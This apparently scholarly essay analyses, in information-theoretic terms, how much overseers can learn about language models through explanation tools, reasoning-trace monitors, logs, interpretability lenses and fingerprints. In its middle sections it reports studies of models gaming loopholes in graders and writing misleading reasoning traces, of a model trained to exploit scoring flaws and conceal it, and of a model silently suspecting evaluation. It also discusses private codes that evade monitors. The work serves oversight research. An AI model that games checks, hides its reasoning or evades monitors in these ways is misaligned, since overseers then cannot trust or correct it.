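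A factor of four in reading speed makes little difference. The vectors at a single position after each of the 32 layers occupy 2.1 million bits in total, which would take about 13 hours to read even at 45 bits per second. Zheng and Meister calculate that a person who took in 10 bits per second for 100 years without sleeping would acquire about 30 billion bits. The weights of Llama 3.1 8B occupy 128 billion bits, more than four times as much.

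These ceilings limit how much a person can learn, not how important it is. A yes-or-no attribute needs only 1 bit, and a person could take in the 1,697 bits of a random 100-token prompt in under three minutes. But someone who wants to understand a large computation has to rely on tools to choose which few bits to show.

### Explanations as messages over a query channel

Many explanation tools have no access to a model's activations. The widely used methods LIME and KernelSHAP mask random parts of an input, record how the model's output changes, and estimate how much each part mattered. *The Query Channel* (Karakaya and Ercetin, 2026) treats this procedure as communication, where the explanation is the message, each masked input is one use of the channel, and the model's output is what the receiver gets.

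Suppose the input has d features, such as words or patches of an image. For query t, the explainer draws a mask Z_t of d zeros and ones, replaces the features marked 0 with a neutral value, and gets back one number Y_t. Both methods fit a linear model to the answers:

Y_t = Z_tᵀΦ + noise,

where Φ lists the weights of the features. If only k of the d weights differ from zero and every choice of k features is equally likely, naming the right set takes

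H(S) = log₂ (d choose k) bits,

where S is the set of features that matter.

Karakaya and Ercetin define the capacity C as the largest value of I(Φ; Y | Z) for one query, over all ways of drawing the mask. The channel has no memory, so T queries supply at most TC bits, and reliable recovery of S requires

T ≥ H(S)/C.

If the noise is Gaussian with variance σ², a query with mask z supplies at most ½ log₂(1 + V/σ²) bits, where V is the variance of zᵀΦ before the explainer has seen any answers.

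Suppose 5 of the 100 tokens in a prompt affect the model's score for some answer, and their weights are independent Gaussian variables with unit variance. There are 75,287,520 ways to choose five tokens, so identifying the right set takes 26.2 bits. V reaches its maximum of 5 when every token is visible.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Most bits per query | Fewest queries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.48 | 6 |
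| 1 | 1.29 | 21 |
| 10 | 0.035 | 744 |

With noise of 0.1, five queries provide at most 22.4 bits. By Fano's inequality, an explainer that stops after five queries returns the wrong set at least 10% of the time.

The requirement is much higher if all the weights matter, as KernelSHAP allows. Specifying each of 100 weights to one part in 100 takes about 664 bits. The variance V can then reach 100, so at the same noise level a query supplies up to 6.64 bits, and the explainer needs about 100 queries. Karakaya and Ercetin use this contrast to explain why methods that assume few important features need fewer queries.

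The bound is loose because the capacity also counts information about the sizes of the weights. The query that supplies 4.48 bits leaves every token visible, so its answer gives no information about which tokens matter. Six queries are too few to separate all 100 tokens. Six masks allow only 2⁶ = 64 patterns of hiding or showing a token, so some tokens must share a pattern, and no method can tell those apart. Karakaya and Ercetin argue that an exhaustive search succeeds whenever H(S)/T is below capacity, but this example shows that this condition isn't enough when the number of queries is fixed.

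### The strong converse and the assumed noise

Fano's inequality shows only that some errors must remain when the queries supply too few bits. Karakaya and Ercetin state a stronger result, adapted from a 1957 theorem by Jacob Wolfowitz. Let the number of possible explanations grow as 2^(TR), where R is the number of bits needed per query. If R exceeds C, then

probability of error ≥ 1 − e^(−AT)

for some positive constant A that depends on the channel. The probability of naming the right explanation therefore falls to zero exponentially fast, whatever the explainer's computing power.

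This doesn't follow from their definition of capacity, which maximizes over masks but keeps the distribution of explanations fixed. Suppose there is no noise, and half of the possible explanations make the model answer 0 to every query. Each of the others makes it give a different random-looking sequence of zeros and ones. A single answer is 1 a quarter of the time, so it carries 0.81 bits. When R is 0.95, which is above this capacity, an explainer can still identify nearly all the explanations with random-looking sequences, so its error rate stays near one half instead of approaching 1.

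Maximizing over distributions of explanations as well would repair the argument but might raise the capacity. The same change is needed for explainers that choose each mask after seeing earlier answers, which Karakaya and Ercetin also mean to cover. Such an explainer can first find which part of the input matters and then ask questions more informative than any first question could be. The query counts in the table rely only on the limit of TC bits, which holds for masks drawn in advance, as in LIME and KernelSHAP.

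The noise is a more serious problem for claims of impossibility. A neural network usually gives the same answer each time it gets the same masked input, so most of the "noise" is misfit, the difference between the network's answer and the best linear approximation. Karakaya and Ercetin model this misfit as Gaussian noise and describe the result as a worst-case lower bound on capacity. But proving that an explanation is unrecoverable requires an upper bound. If the true capacity is higher than the Gaussian figure, a decoder that models the misfit may recover an explanation that the calculation implies is unrecoverable.

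In one test, Karakaya and Ercetin added fixed interactions between pairs of features to a simulated model with no random noise. As the interactions grew, the error rates of two linear decoders stopped falling to zero, which they attribute to a shortage of information. But anyone who knew the interactions could subtract them exactly and recover the linear part, so the test shows a limit of linear decoders, not of the queries.

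For a deterministic model, the safe upper bound is again the number of bits in the answers. A 16-bit answer carries at most 16 bits, so identifying 5 of 100 tokens takes at least two queries. This bound holds for any kind of misfit, but it rules out almost nothing.

### Experiments on the query channel

Karakaya and Ercetin tested the theory on simulated models, not trained networks. In the main experiment, 2 of 12 features mattered and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. They compared an exhaustive search over all 66 pairs of features with two kinds of regression. They used lasso, which favours solutions with few nonzero weights, in place of LIME, and ordinary least squares in place of KernelSHAP.

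The exhaustive search went abruptly from failure to success around the number of queries at which the estimated information reached the 6.04 bits needed to identify a pair. Lasso needed more queries, and least squares needed the most. With query counts between those needed by the exhaustive search and Lasso, the answers contained enough information to identify the pair, but Lasso often failed to do so. An exhaustive search is feasible for 66 pairs but would be slow for the 75 million sets in the 100-token example.

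They also varied how detailed the explanation was. Their test model summed the brightness of the face in a photograph of an astronaut and added Gaussian noise. The explainer divided the photograph into regions and had to find the face using a fixed number of queries. With 800 queries, it found the face when the photograph had about 60 regions, but not when it treated about 10,000 pixels separately. With 300 queries, the match with the true face region was good at well under 150 regions but had collapsed by about 300 regions.

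Karakaya and Ercetin interpret the collapse as running out of capacity, because finer regions raise H(S) while the queries supply about the same information. However, at 300 regions a linear regression also has as many unknowns as equations, and naming 10 regions out of 300 takes only 60 bits, or 0.2 bits per query. The collapse could therefore come from the regression method. In other tests, they estimated the information directly, and Lasso's results got worse once the entropy exceeded the estimate. This fits their interpretation better, although it comes from only one practical decoder.

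### Monitoring a reasoning trace

Capacity seldom limits a monitor that reads a model's reasoning trace. A trace of 1,000 tokens can hold up to 16,969 bits, while the monitor usually has to determine only one yes-or-no attribute, such as whether the model's code cheats on its tests. The trace may still lack that bit, or the monitor may fail to find it.

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* treats both. Let X be the prompt, Z the trace, O the output and Y an attribute that depends only on the prompt and output. Then

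I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | X, Y).

As before, the trace can help only if the left side is positive. But a positive value isn't enough, because all the information may be in the last term. For example, a trace might reveal which variable names the model will use in its code but not whether the code cheats.

The paper also proves that an ideal monitor gains at most √(2 I(Y; Z | X)) in accuracy from reading the trace, with information measured in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits). If the trace holds 0.01 bits about the attribute, accuracy can rise by at most 12 percentage points. For a balanced yes-or-no attribute, the bound is vacuous from 0.18 bits upward, where it allows a gain of 50 points or more, because a guess is already right half the time and accuracy can't rise by more than 50 points.

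A practical monitor does worse than the ideal one for two reasons. The paper calls one the information gap, which measures how far the monitor's expectation of the output, given the prompt and trace, is from the model's real behaviour. The other is elicitation error, which measures how badly the monitor would judge the attribute even if it knew the output. The loss in accuracy is at most

√(2 × (information gap + elicitation error)).

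If a model writes its traces in a private code, an outside monitor has a large information gap. Using the model as its own monitor removes that gap but not the elicitation error. According to the paper, elicitation error probably dominates for current models, which have limited ability to reason in hidden codes. Monitors more often fail because a plausible excuse or an instruction planted in the text misleads them.

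The experiments trained 7-billion-parameter models with reinforcement learning on three tasks with deliberate loopholes. In a coding task, the model could pass by writing code for the two tests it was given. In a mathematics task, the grader accepted any negative number. In a task on translating theorems into the formal language Lean, an empty statement passed as long as it compiled. The monitor was another 7-billion-parameter model that received the prompt and trace.

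In the mathematics and Lean tasks, training for the task reward alone made traces misleading. The model wrote what looked like honest reasoning and then gave an answer that used the loophole, and the monitor's accuracy fell sharply. Rewarding the model for satisfying the monitor made this worse in all three tasks. Adding a reward for I(O; Z | X) kept the monitor accurate in the coding and mathematics tasks. With this reward, the coding model stopped cheating and the mathematics model never cheated. On Lean, the model cheated substantially less but did not stop, and the reward preserved less of the monitor's accuracy.

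A judge model also scored each trace from 0 to 4 for coverage, meaning how completely it accounts for the final answer.

| Training reward | Coding | Mathematics | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
| Task and satisfying the monitor | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Task, satisfying the monitor, and information | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

Coverage is a poor proxy for the monitor's accuracy. On mathematics, pressure to satisfy the monitor raised coverage by more than a point while the monitor became less accurate.

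The information reward relies on a rough estimate that compares the probability of each answer given its own trace with that answer's average probability given 16 traces for the same prompt. The estimate can't exceed log₂ 16 = 4 bits, however much information the trace contains. A model could also try to raise the estimate by copying its answer into the trace. When the researchers told a larger model that the grader rewarded traces that made the answer predictable, the share of traces with at least two copies of the answer rose from 3.8% to 55.1%. But a judge found deliberate attempts to exploit the grader in only about 1% of traces, and the estimate changed little.

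The analysis leaves out attributes of the computation that don't show in the output, such as whether the model suspects that it is being tested. A trace could be useful for learning about these attributes even if I(O; Z | X) were zero, and a large value wouldn't guarantee that the trace is useful.

### Minimum cuts over unlogged interfaces

Many deployed systems are agents, in which a language model calls tools, reads stored notes and exchanges messages with other programs. An overseer with the weights, the software settings and a log of everything the model read and wrote can replay the run and recover its activations up to rounding. If the log is missing some inputs, a minimum cut can bound how much of the model's state the overseer can't recover.

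Let L be the log, A the activations, and C a set of unlogged values through which every missing input must pass to reach the model. If L and C together determine the activations, then

H(A | L) ≤ H(C | L) ≤ number of bits in C.

The separating-set argument also applies here, but a small cut now helps the overseer because the bound limits what remains hidden instead of what can be recovered.

Suppose an agent built on Llama 3.1 8B searches the web and finds 50,000 tokens of text. Another model condenses this text to a 200-token summary, and the agent reads the summary but not the original text. The agent also reads a private scratchpad of 1,000 tokens to which other programs can write. The log contains the rest of the agent's text. The web text could hold 848,000 bits, but it influences the agent only through the summary, so the smallest cut contains the summary and the scratchpad.

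| Also logged | Smallest unlogged cut | Most hidden bits |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Summary and scratchpad | 20,362 |
| Summary | Scratchpad | 16,969 |
| Scratchpad | Summary | 3,394 |
| Summary and scratchpad | None | 0 |

Logging the 200-token summary is worthwhile because such a short record removes the whole web route. Logging the 50,000 tokens of web pages instead would leave the summary uncertain if the condensing model chose its words at random. Adding the capacities of several unlogged interfaces gives a valid upper bound even if they carry related information, because their joint entropy can't exceed the sum.

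The table covers a single reading of each interface. If other programs rewrite the scratchpad before each of 100 steps, its contents over the whole run could hold 1.7 million bits. The bound also fails if the analyst overlooks an interface, such as tool results, shared memory or messages from other agents, just as a cut inside a transformer fails if it leaves out a skip connection.

Someone who sees only an agent's outputs usually can't fill these gaps. *Observability of Latent States in Generative AI Models* proves that different sequences of internal states can produce the same output tokens, and describes modified versions of standard language models in which this happens.

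An agent can have a large hidden capacity without the hidden values affecting what it does. A scratchpad may be irrelevant when the agent passes a sum to a calculator but decisive when it plans a journey. An analyst can test this by replaying a step with the same logged text but an empty or altered scratchpad, and comparing the probabilities of the agent's possible actions. If the probabilities change, the scratchpad matters for that step. If they don't, it may still matter in another task, so the test can't replace the bound.

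### Feedback into the model

Capacity also limits what an overseer can put into a model. A person who chooses the better of two answers supplies at most 1 bit. At one comparison a minute, that is at most 480 bits in an eight-hour day.

Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, models human feedback as two channels in series. The first turns what people want into a judgment, and the second turns that judgment into a label or comment. By the data-processing inequality, the feedback carries no more information about what people want than the lower-capacity channel can carry. Cao uses Fano's inequality to derive a minimum error rate from this limit. As in the earlier example with 1,024 prompts, a learner whose feedback gives it 4 bits of information about which of 1,024 equally likely targets is correct errs at least half the time.

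Cao's conclusion that more labels alone can't overcome this limit is right if each label concerns a new target, because the learner then has only 4 bits for each decision. If the target stays the same, separate labels can supply different bits about it. Three 4-bit labels could in principle supply the 10 bits needed to identify one target among 1,024. Limited feedback capacity may therefore slow the learning of stable preferences without setting a permanent minimum on error.

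## What tools recover and how much an overseer needs

A tool's results show how much one overseer read from an activation, which may be less than the capacity bound allows. In 2026, Anthropic released two tools that turn an activation into words. Both can convey only a small part of the information that fits in a residual-stream vector, and the researchers measured their coverage as a share of variance, not in bits.

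### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a way to read the words that a model is disposed to say, whether or not it goes on to say them. The researchers take the Jacobian from the residual stream after a given layer to the stream after the last layer, at the same position and at every later one. They average it over positions and over 1,000 prompts, which gives one square matrix J per layer. To read an activation h, they multiply it by J and apply the model's usual final step, which turns a vector into a probability for each token:

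softmax(W · norm(J h)),

where norm is the model's rescaling step and W is the matrix that produces the token scores. The most probable tokens form the readout.

Averaging removes effects that depend on the context. If an activation makes a word more likely in some contexts and less likely in others, the two effects cancel, as the slopes of the sine unit averaged to almost zero. Averaging suits a search for general dispositions, but it means J does not measure how much information gets through the later layers.

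Each token has its own direction in the residual stream, and the researchers found that no more than about 25 of these directions are meaningfully active at once. They use the term J-space for the set of activations that can be made by adding up to about 25 of these directions with nonnegative weights. The J-space part of an activation never accounted for more than 10% of the variance.

The readout is even smaller when measured in bits. Naming 25 of the 128,256 tokens in Llama 3.1 8B's vocabulary takes 341 bits, and a 16-bit strength for each adds 400. The total is about 1% of the 65,536 bits that one vector can hold. Keeping only a few tokens causes the loss, since the full product J h has as many numbers as h and determines h whenever J is invertible.

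The researchers tested whether this small part matters by changing it. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" stood out in the readout just before the answer. When they replaced the activation's component along the "Soccer" direction with one of equal size along "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby".

They also recorded the typical activation for each of many concepts and split it into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part held a median of 6–7% of the variance. They then swapped one concept for another, scaling every change to the same size.

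| What the researchers swapped | Swaps that put the new answer in the model's top five |
|---|---|
| The lens directions themselves | 88% |
| The J-space part of the concept's activation | 59% |
| The rest of the concept's activation | 5% |

The 5% effect fell to zero when the relevant J-space components were also held fixed in all layers, so even it had gone through the J-space.

Swaps also work on steps that the model never writes down. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. "Spider" appeared in the readout partway through the layers, and replacing it with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language, continent and currency. When the researchers deleted the most active J-space contents throughout the text,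 the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its multi-step reasoning fell to nearly zero.

When a word is missing from the lens's readout, an overseer can't conclude that the model lacks the concept. In one test, the model read a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When asked to predict that word, the model gave an adjective, but "adjective" never appeared in the readout. When the model was asked instead what part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared in the readout at three positions in the same passage. The model used the grammatical fact in both cases, but the lens showed it only in the second. The lens also covers only concepts that have a single token, and its readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the layers.

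### Explanations that have to rebuild the activation

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model to work together. One copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of a token and writes an explanation of fewer than 500 tokens. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the explanation and tries to reproduce the original activation. Nobody knows what an activation encodes, so Anthropic counts an explanation as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction.

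The score is the fraction of variance explained,

1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²),

where ĥ is the reconstruction and h̄ is the mean activation. Always guessing the mean scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The researchers first trained both copies on summaries that another Claude model had written of the text leading up to each activation, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the verbalizer for explanations that the reconstructor could use, and the scores rose to between 0.6 and 0.8.

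The explanations sometimes contain information that is missing from the model's output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They generated explanations for 50 random tokens in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any explanation mentioned a test. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the suspicion never appeared in the model's output. They flagged 2 of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations.

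In another test, an AI agent had to find out why a model behaved oddly. The model's makers had trained it to exploit supposed flaws in the systems that score AI answers, and to hide this. Agents with the explanations could find this cause without seeing any of the training data. The researchers had not reliably observed this with earlier tools.

However, the explanations contain many false claims, and training did not reduce their rate. For a text about Korean historical records, one explanation named a chronicle that the text never mentions. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more often true. The verbalizer is a full language model, so it can add plausible guesses that the activation does not support. An overseer therefore can't count every bit in the explanation as information about the activation.

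### Why variance explained is not bits recovered

A score of 0.7 can correspond to almost any number of bits. Suppose that the 4,096 numbers in a vector were independent Gaussian variables with equal variance. Rate–distortion theory, which gives the fewest bits needed to describe a quantity to a given accuracy, would then require

4,096 × ½ log₂(1/0.3) = 3,557 bits

for a score of 0.7. Suppose instead that a single direction holds 70% of the variance. Describing the position along that direction with an error of 1% of its variance takes 3.3 bits and already gives a score of 0.69.

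Real activations must be closer to the uneven case than the even one. Five hundred tokens of readable prose hold about 1,500 bits, at the 3.05 bits per token measured for novels. If the numbers in a vector of this width were independent and varied equally, 1,500 bits could give a score of at most 0.40, well below what the autoencoders reach.

A tool can also explain nearly all of an activation's variance and still miss everything the overseer wants to know. Let an activation be 10A + B, where A and B are each −1 or 1 at random. A tool that recovers only A explains 99% of the variance but obtains only one of the two bits, and an overseer who wanted B learns nothing. Similarly, in the lens experiments, 6–7% of the variance in a concept's activation had most of the effect on what the model reported.

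The autoencoder results fit this too. Throughout training, the autoencoder for Opus 4.6 explained less variance than those for two smaller Claude models, but it did best on four of five tests of what the explanations reveal. The comparison is only suggestive because the target models differed. On one of the tests, the Opus 4.6 autoencoder's accuracy rose from 83% to 86% over all of its reinforcement learning.

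The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a cleaner test by Korznikov and colleagues, who built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions. They then trained sparse autoencoders, a common tool that describes each activation as a combination of a few learned directions. Two kinds of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance, but their learned directions closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 true ones.

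### Information that a reader can't use

In early experiments without the initial training on summaries, some of the natural language autoencoders began producing garbled text that the reconstructor could decode but people could not, and their scores kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the final versions for a private code by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so the reconstructor was mostly using the ordinary meaning of the text.

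Mutual information can't distinguish readable text from garbled text, because it assumes a reader with unlimited ability. Xu, Zhao and colleagues proposed an alternative in *A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints* (2020), often called V-information. Let V be a class of permitted readers, for example all linear probes. Each reader f turns an activation x into probabilities for the values t of the target T, and can also give probabilities without seeing any activation. Define

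- H_V(T | X) as the lowest average of −log₂ f(t | x) that any reader in V achieves when it sees the activation
- H_V(T) as the lowest average of −log₂ f(t) that any reader in V achieves when it sees nothing.

The usable information is the difference,

I_V(X → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | X).

If V contains every possible reader, the usable information equals the mutual information. Suppose an activation holds two independent fair bits and the target is 1 when they differ. The activation determines the target, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But the best linear probe predicts 50% every time, so the usable information for linear probes is zero. A reader that can also multiply the two values gets the full bit.

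Ciphers are the extreme case. With a public-key cipher, anyone can encrypt a message using the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it efficiently. Suppose someone encrypts the random 100-token prompt this way. The encrypted text and the public key together determine the prompt, so they contain all 1,697 bits of information about it. If the cipher is secure, a reader limited to a feasible amount of computation can use practically none of that information before the text is decrypted, and all 1,697 bits afterward.

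Processing can therefore increase usable information, although it can't increase mutual information. The overseer in the example is much like someone without the private key. The single vector may determine the prompt, but nobody knows an efficient way to recover the prompt from it.

A ceiling from a cut also limits usable information, which can't exceed mutual information as long as V includes a reader that ignores the activation and states the true base rates. An analyst can estimate usable information from below by training a reader and measuring its average loss on new examples. If the reader fails, the analyst learns much less, because a different reader, or the same kind with better training, might succeed.

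### Recovering features in superposition

Shi and colleagues organize much of their survey around this dependence on the reader. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features' directions overlap and reading one feature picks up interference from others.

In the smallest example, two features share one number, h = f₁ − f₂, where each feature is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. A reader that treats positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second is wrong only when both are active. For p = 0.01, it explains 99% of the variance of each feature. The best linear reader explains 50%, no matter how rare the features are. A poor result from a linear probe therefore doesn't show that a feature is missing.

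The same difference appears in larger codes. If at most k of d possible features are active at once, a proof for fairly small k shows that the layer's width must grow nearly as k² for a single linear map to recover every such combination. Searching for the sparsest set of features that explains the activation can succeed with a width proportional to k log(d/k), if the feature directions are suitably arranged. Doubling k therefore roughly quadruples the width needed for the linear map but at most doubles the width sufficient for the search.

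Some information is lost from the activation, so no reader can recover it. Suppose three features share a plane, with their directions 120 degrees apart. A simple nonlinear reader can recover any one of them exactly if it is the only one active. But if all three are equally active, their contributions cancel and the activation is zero, the same as when none is active.

Tools can also recover less than a simple linear probe does. For a transformer trained on chess games, linear probes scored 0.98 on a measure of how well they identified facts about the board, while the best sparse autoencoders scored 0.48 on the same activations. The probes had an advantage because they were trained on labelled examples of each fact, and the autoencoders were not.

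All these limits apply to the activation vector at one place in the network. But a feature may be spread across several layers, and Shi and colleagues found no published capacity bound for that case. Adding up the layers' widths would not give one, because each layer's vector depends on the previous one. Anyone deriving a bound would also have to specify whether the overseer reads several layers together or only what one layer passes to the next.

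Bit counts already cover several layers at once. No result yet limits how many separate features an overseer could read from several layers with a given kind of reader.

### Limits that do not come from capacity

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats an explanation as a simpler function g that is meant to predict a model f. The measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity K, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the function. Rao's complexity gap theorem states that if

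K(g) < K(f) − c,

where c is a constant that depends only on the programming language, then g and f differ on at least one input. The proof takes one step. If they agreed everywhere, the shortest program for g would also compute f, and f could not be the more complex of the two.

A 200-token explanation holds at most 3,394 bits, while the weights of Llama 3.1 8B occupy 128 billion. Unless some extremely short program reproduces the model, an explanation of that length must be wrong about some output. Nobody can compute K, the length of the shortest such program, for a model like this. The theorem also guarantees only one error, possibly on an input nobody will ever send. It doesn't apply to an explanation of one run or one attribute, because such an explanation doesn't try to reproduce the whole function.

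Rao also claims that for a random yes-or-no function of n bits, almost any shortening of the full table of 2^n answers forces errors on at least a quarter of the inputs. This is too strong. An explanation that lists 90% of the answers and gives "no" for the rest is about 10% shorter than the table and wrong on about 5% of inputs. The counting argument in the proof supports the claim only for explanations less than about 18% as long as the table.

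Tools are also limited in which states they can tell apart. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) describes every observer by a partition, which groups together the situations that look identical to that observer. Anything the observer computes must be the same for all the situations in a group. If an interpretability probe gives different readings for two inputs, the model's activations must differ too. But matching readings don't prove that the activations match if the probe can give the same reading for different activations.

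A tool with b bits of output can have at most 2^b groups, so capacity limits the number of groups but does not determine where their boundaries lie. If an overseer wants one particular bit of a 65,536-bit vector, a probe that outputs only that bit succeeds with two groups, while a probe that copies every other bit has 2^65,535 groups and fails completely.

Mahran concludes from this that another monitor adds discriminating power only if it separates at least one pair of situations that all the existing monitors merge. Running the Jacobian lens twice adds nothing, but a text explanation may help if it separates two activations with the same top words. A related result is that a model able to draw all the distinctions a weaker model draws could in principle imitate it exactly, and an evaluator who sees only behaviour could not then tell the two apart. The theory treats distinctions as all-or-nothing,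 so it doesn't cover a noisy probe that separates two states only some of the time.

### Counting steps instead of bits

A cut measures how much can pass between two parts of a graph at once. The graph's length limits how much hidden sequential reasoning a model can do. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) measure this length in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*.

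To measure opaque serial depth, an analyst first breaks a network's computation into simple steps, such as adding or multiplying two numbers or applying a function to one number. Steps that can run in parallel count as one, so adding 4,096 numbers in pairs takes 12 steps. The depth of a computation is the longest path in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that performs it. The analyst then marks some nodes as interpretable, such as the tokens the model writes, and takes the greatest depth between marked nodes.

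One of their examples is a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four rectified linear units and one output. The first hidden layer takes 2 steps, one to multiply and one to apply the unit's function. The second takes 4, because it also adds four numbers. The output takes 3, for a total of 9.

Finding the shallowest circuit is usually intractable, but the depth of any circuit for the same network is an upper bound on the minimum. For Google's Gemma 3 models, with tokens as the only interpretable nodes, the bounds range from 4,490 steps for the 1-billion-parameter model to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter model. Doubling the text length adds only 20 steps for the largest model.

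The model's design affects the depth of hidden computation more. In a recurrent network, hidden computation can continue from one token to the next, so its depth grows in proportion to the length of the text. The depth grows much further if the model passes unreadable vectors, instead of written reasoning, back to its first layer. If a model keeps an unreadable memory between runs, the depth has no limit.

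Depth and capacity can vary independently. Copying a whole residual-stream vector takes no computation but moves 65,536 bits, while a thousand operations in sequence can all act on a single bit. Depth depends on which nodes count as interpretable. If a tool made the residual stream readable halfway through the layers, the longest hidden stretch of a forward pass would be about half as long. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest testing a node's interpretability by asking whether someone who sees only that node can answer questions about the model's reasoning. By that standard, a lens that misses a grammatical fact the model is using would not make the node fully interpretable.

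### Checking takes fewer bits than recovering

An overseer may not need to recover the computation at all. Suppose it has replayed a logged run and wants to check that one 65,536-bit vector matches the original. Checking with certainty would require all 65,536 bits in the worst case, but a random 64-bit fingerprint is enough to make the check almost certain.

1. Treat each vector as a whole number of up to 65,536 binary digits.
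2. Choose a random prime number between 2³¹ and 2³².
3. Divide the original vector's number by the prime, and send the prime and the remainder, at 32 bits each.
4. The overseer divides the replayed vector's number by the same prime and compares the remainders.

Equal vectors always match, and different vectors match only if the prime divides the difference between the two numbers. At most 2,114 primes of this size can divide that difference, because the product of any more would exceed its largest possible value. There are about 98 million primes to choose from, so the chance that two different vectors match is at most 1 in 46,000.

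For a fixed error rate, the length of the fingerprint grows only as log n, where n is the length of the strings in bits. With a 1% chance of error, for example, 64 bits are enough to compare strings of 30 million bits. If both sides agree on the prime in advance and keep it secret from anyone who could alter the vectors, they need to send only the remainder.

Rudolf Ahlswede and Gunter Dueck generalized this idea to noisy channels in *Identification via Channels* (1989). In Shannon's problem, the receiver must be able to say which message the sender chose. With n uses of a channel of capacity C, the number of possible messages can be about 2^(nC). Ahlswede and Dueck asked for less. The receiver has one message in mind and only wants to know whether the sender chose it, while the sender doesn't know which message the receiver has in mind. The number of possible messages then rises to about

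2^(2^(nC)),

with the chances of both a false "yes" and a false "no" going to zero as n grows.

The sender uses most of the transmission to send a random number nearly nC bits long, protected by an ordinary error-correcting code. A much shorter transmission then carries a tag computed from the random number and the message. The receiver computes the tag its own message would have produced with that random number and compares it with the tag it received. Each message corresponds to a list of about 2^(nC) tags, one for each possible random number, so the number of possible lists is doubly exponential in n.

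This is consistent with Shannon's limit and Fano's inequality. An overseer can use a 64-bit fingerprint to check a guess about which of 2^65,536 vectors produced it, but can't use it to find the right vector, because trying every possible vector would give an enormous number of false matches. The small error rate applies to a single guess chosen without looking at the fingerprint.

| Task, for one 65,536-bit vector | Bits sent | What the overseer needs |
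|---|---|---|
| Recover any vector exactly | 65,536 | Nothing beforehand |
| Check a match with certainty | 65,536 | A reference vector |
| Check a match, missing at most 1 difference in 46,000 | 64 | A reference vector, and a prime chosen after both vectors are fixed |
| The same check with a prime agreed in advance | 32 | A reference vector, and a prime that stays secret until both vectors are fixed |

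Both fingerprinting and identification rely on a sender that computes the right tag. A neural network doesn't normally do this, so someone must add a program that reads the activations and computes the tag. The overseer must also be able to trust that program, because a company could use a different model, run the advertised one on the side, and report the advertised model's fingerprints. Ahlswede and Dueck's setting also requires random encoding. If each message always produces the same signal, the number of messages that the receiver can test for over an ordinary noisy channel grows only exponentially with n.

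Exact comparison is also fragile, because any rounding difference in the replay would almost certainly change the fingerprint. An overseer could not tell from a mismatch alone whether the cause was rounding or a different model. The overseer would need identical arithmetic in the original run and the replay, or a test that tolerates small differences.

Oversight can still work when capacity is low. If a question has a yes-or-no answer and a trusted program next to the model can compute it, one bit is enough to report the result. Similarly, 64 bits can almost certainly settle a comparison with a known reference. The difficulty is then specifying the question. Nobody has a reference vector for "not deceptive", and a one-bit report on deception is only as reliable as the method used to compute it.

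A high capacity does not guarantee oversight either. An overseer who receives all 65,536 bits of a vector may have no reader that can use them, as with the encrypted prompt. A tool with a wide output may also merge the two states that the overseer needs to tell apart. What a tool finds also depends on which layer it reads. In the model trained to exploit flawed scoring, one natural language autoencoder that read activations just before the middle layer found explicit references to the flaws. Others that read activations two-thirds of the way through the model did not, although the vectors there had the same number of dimensions.
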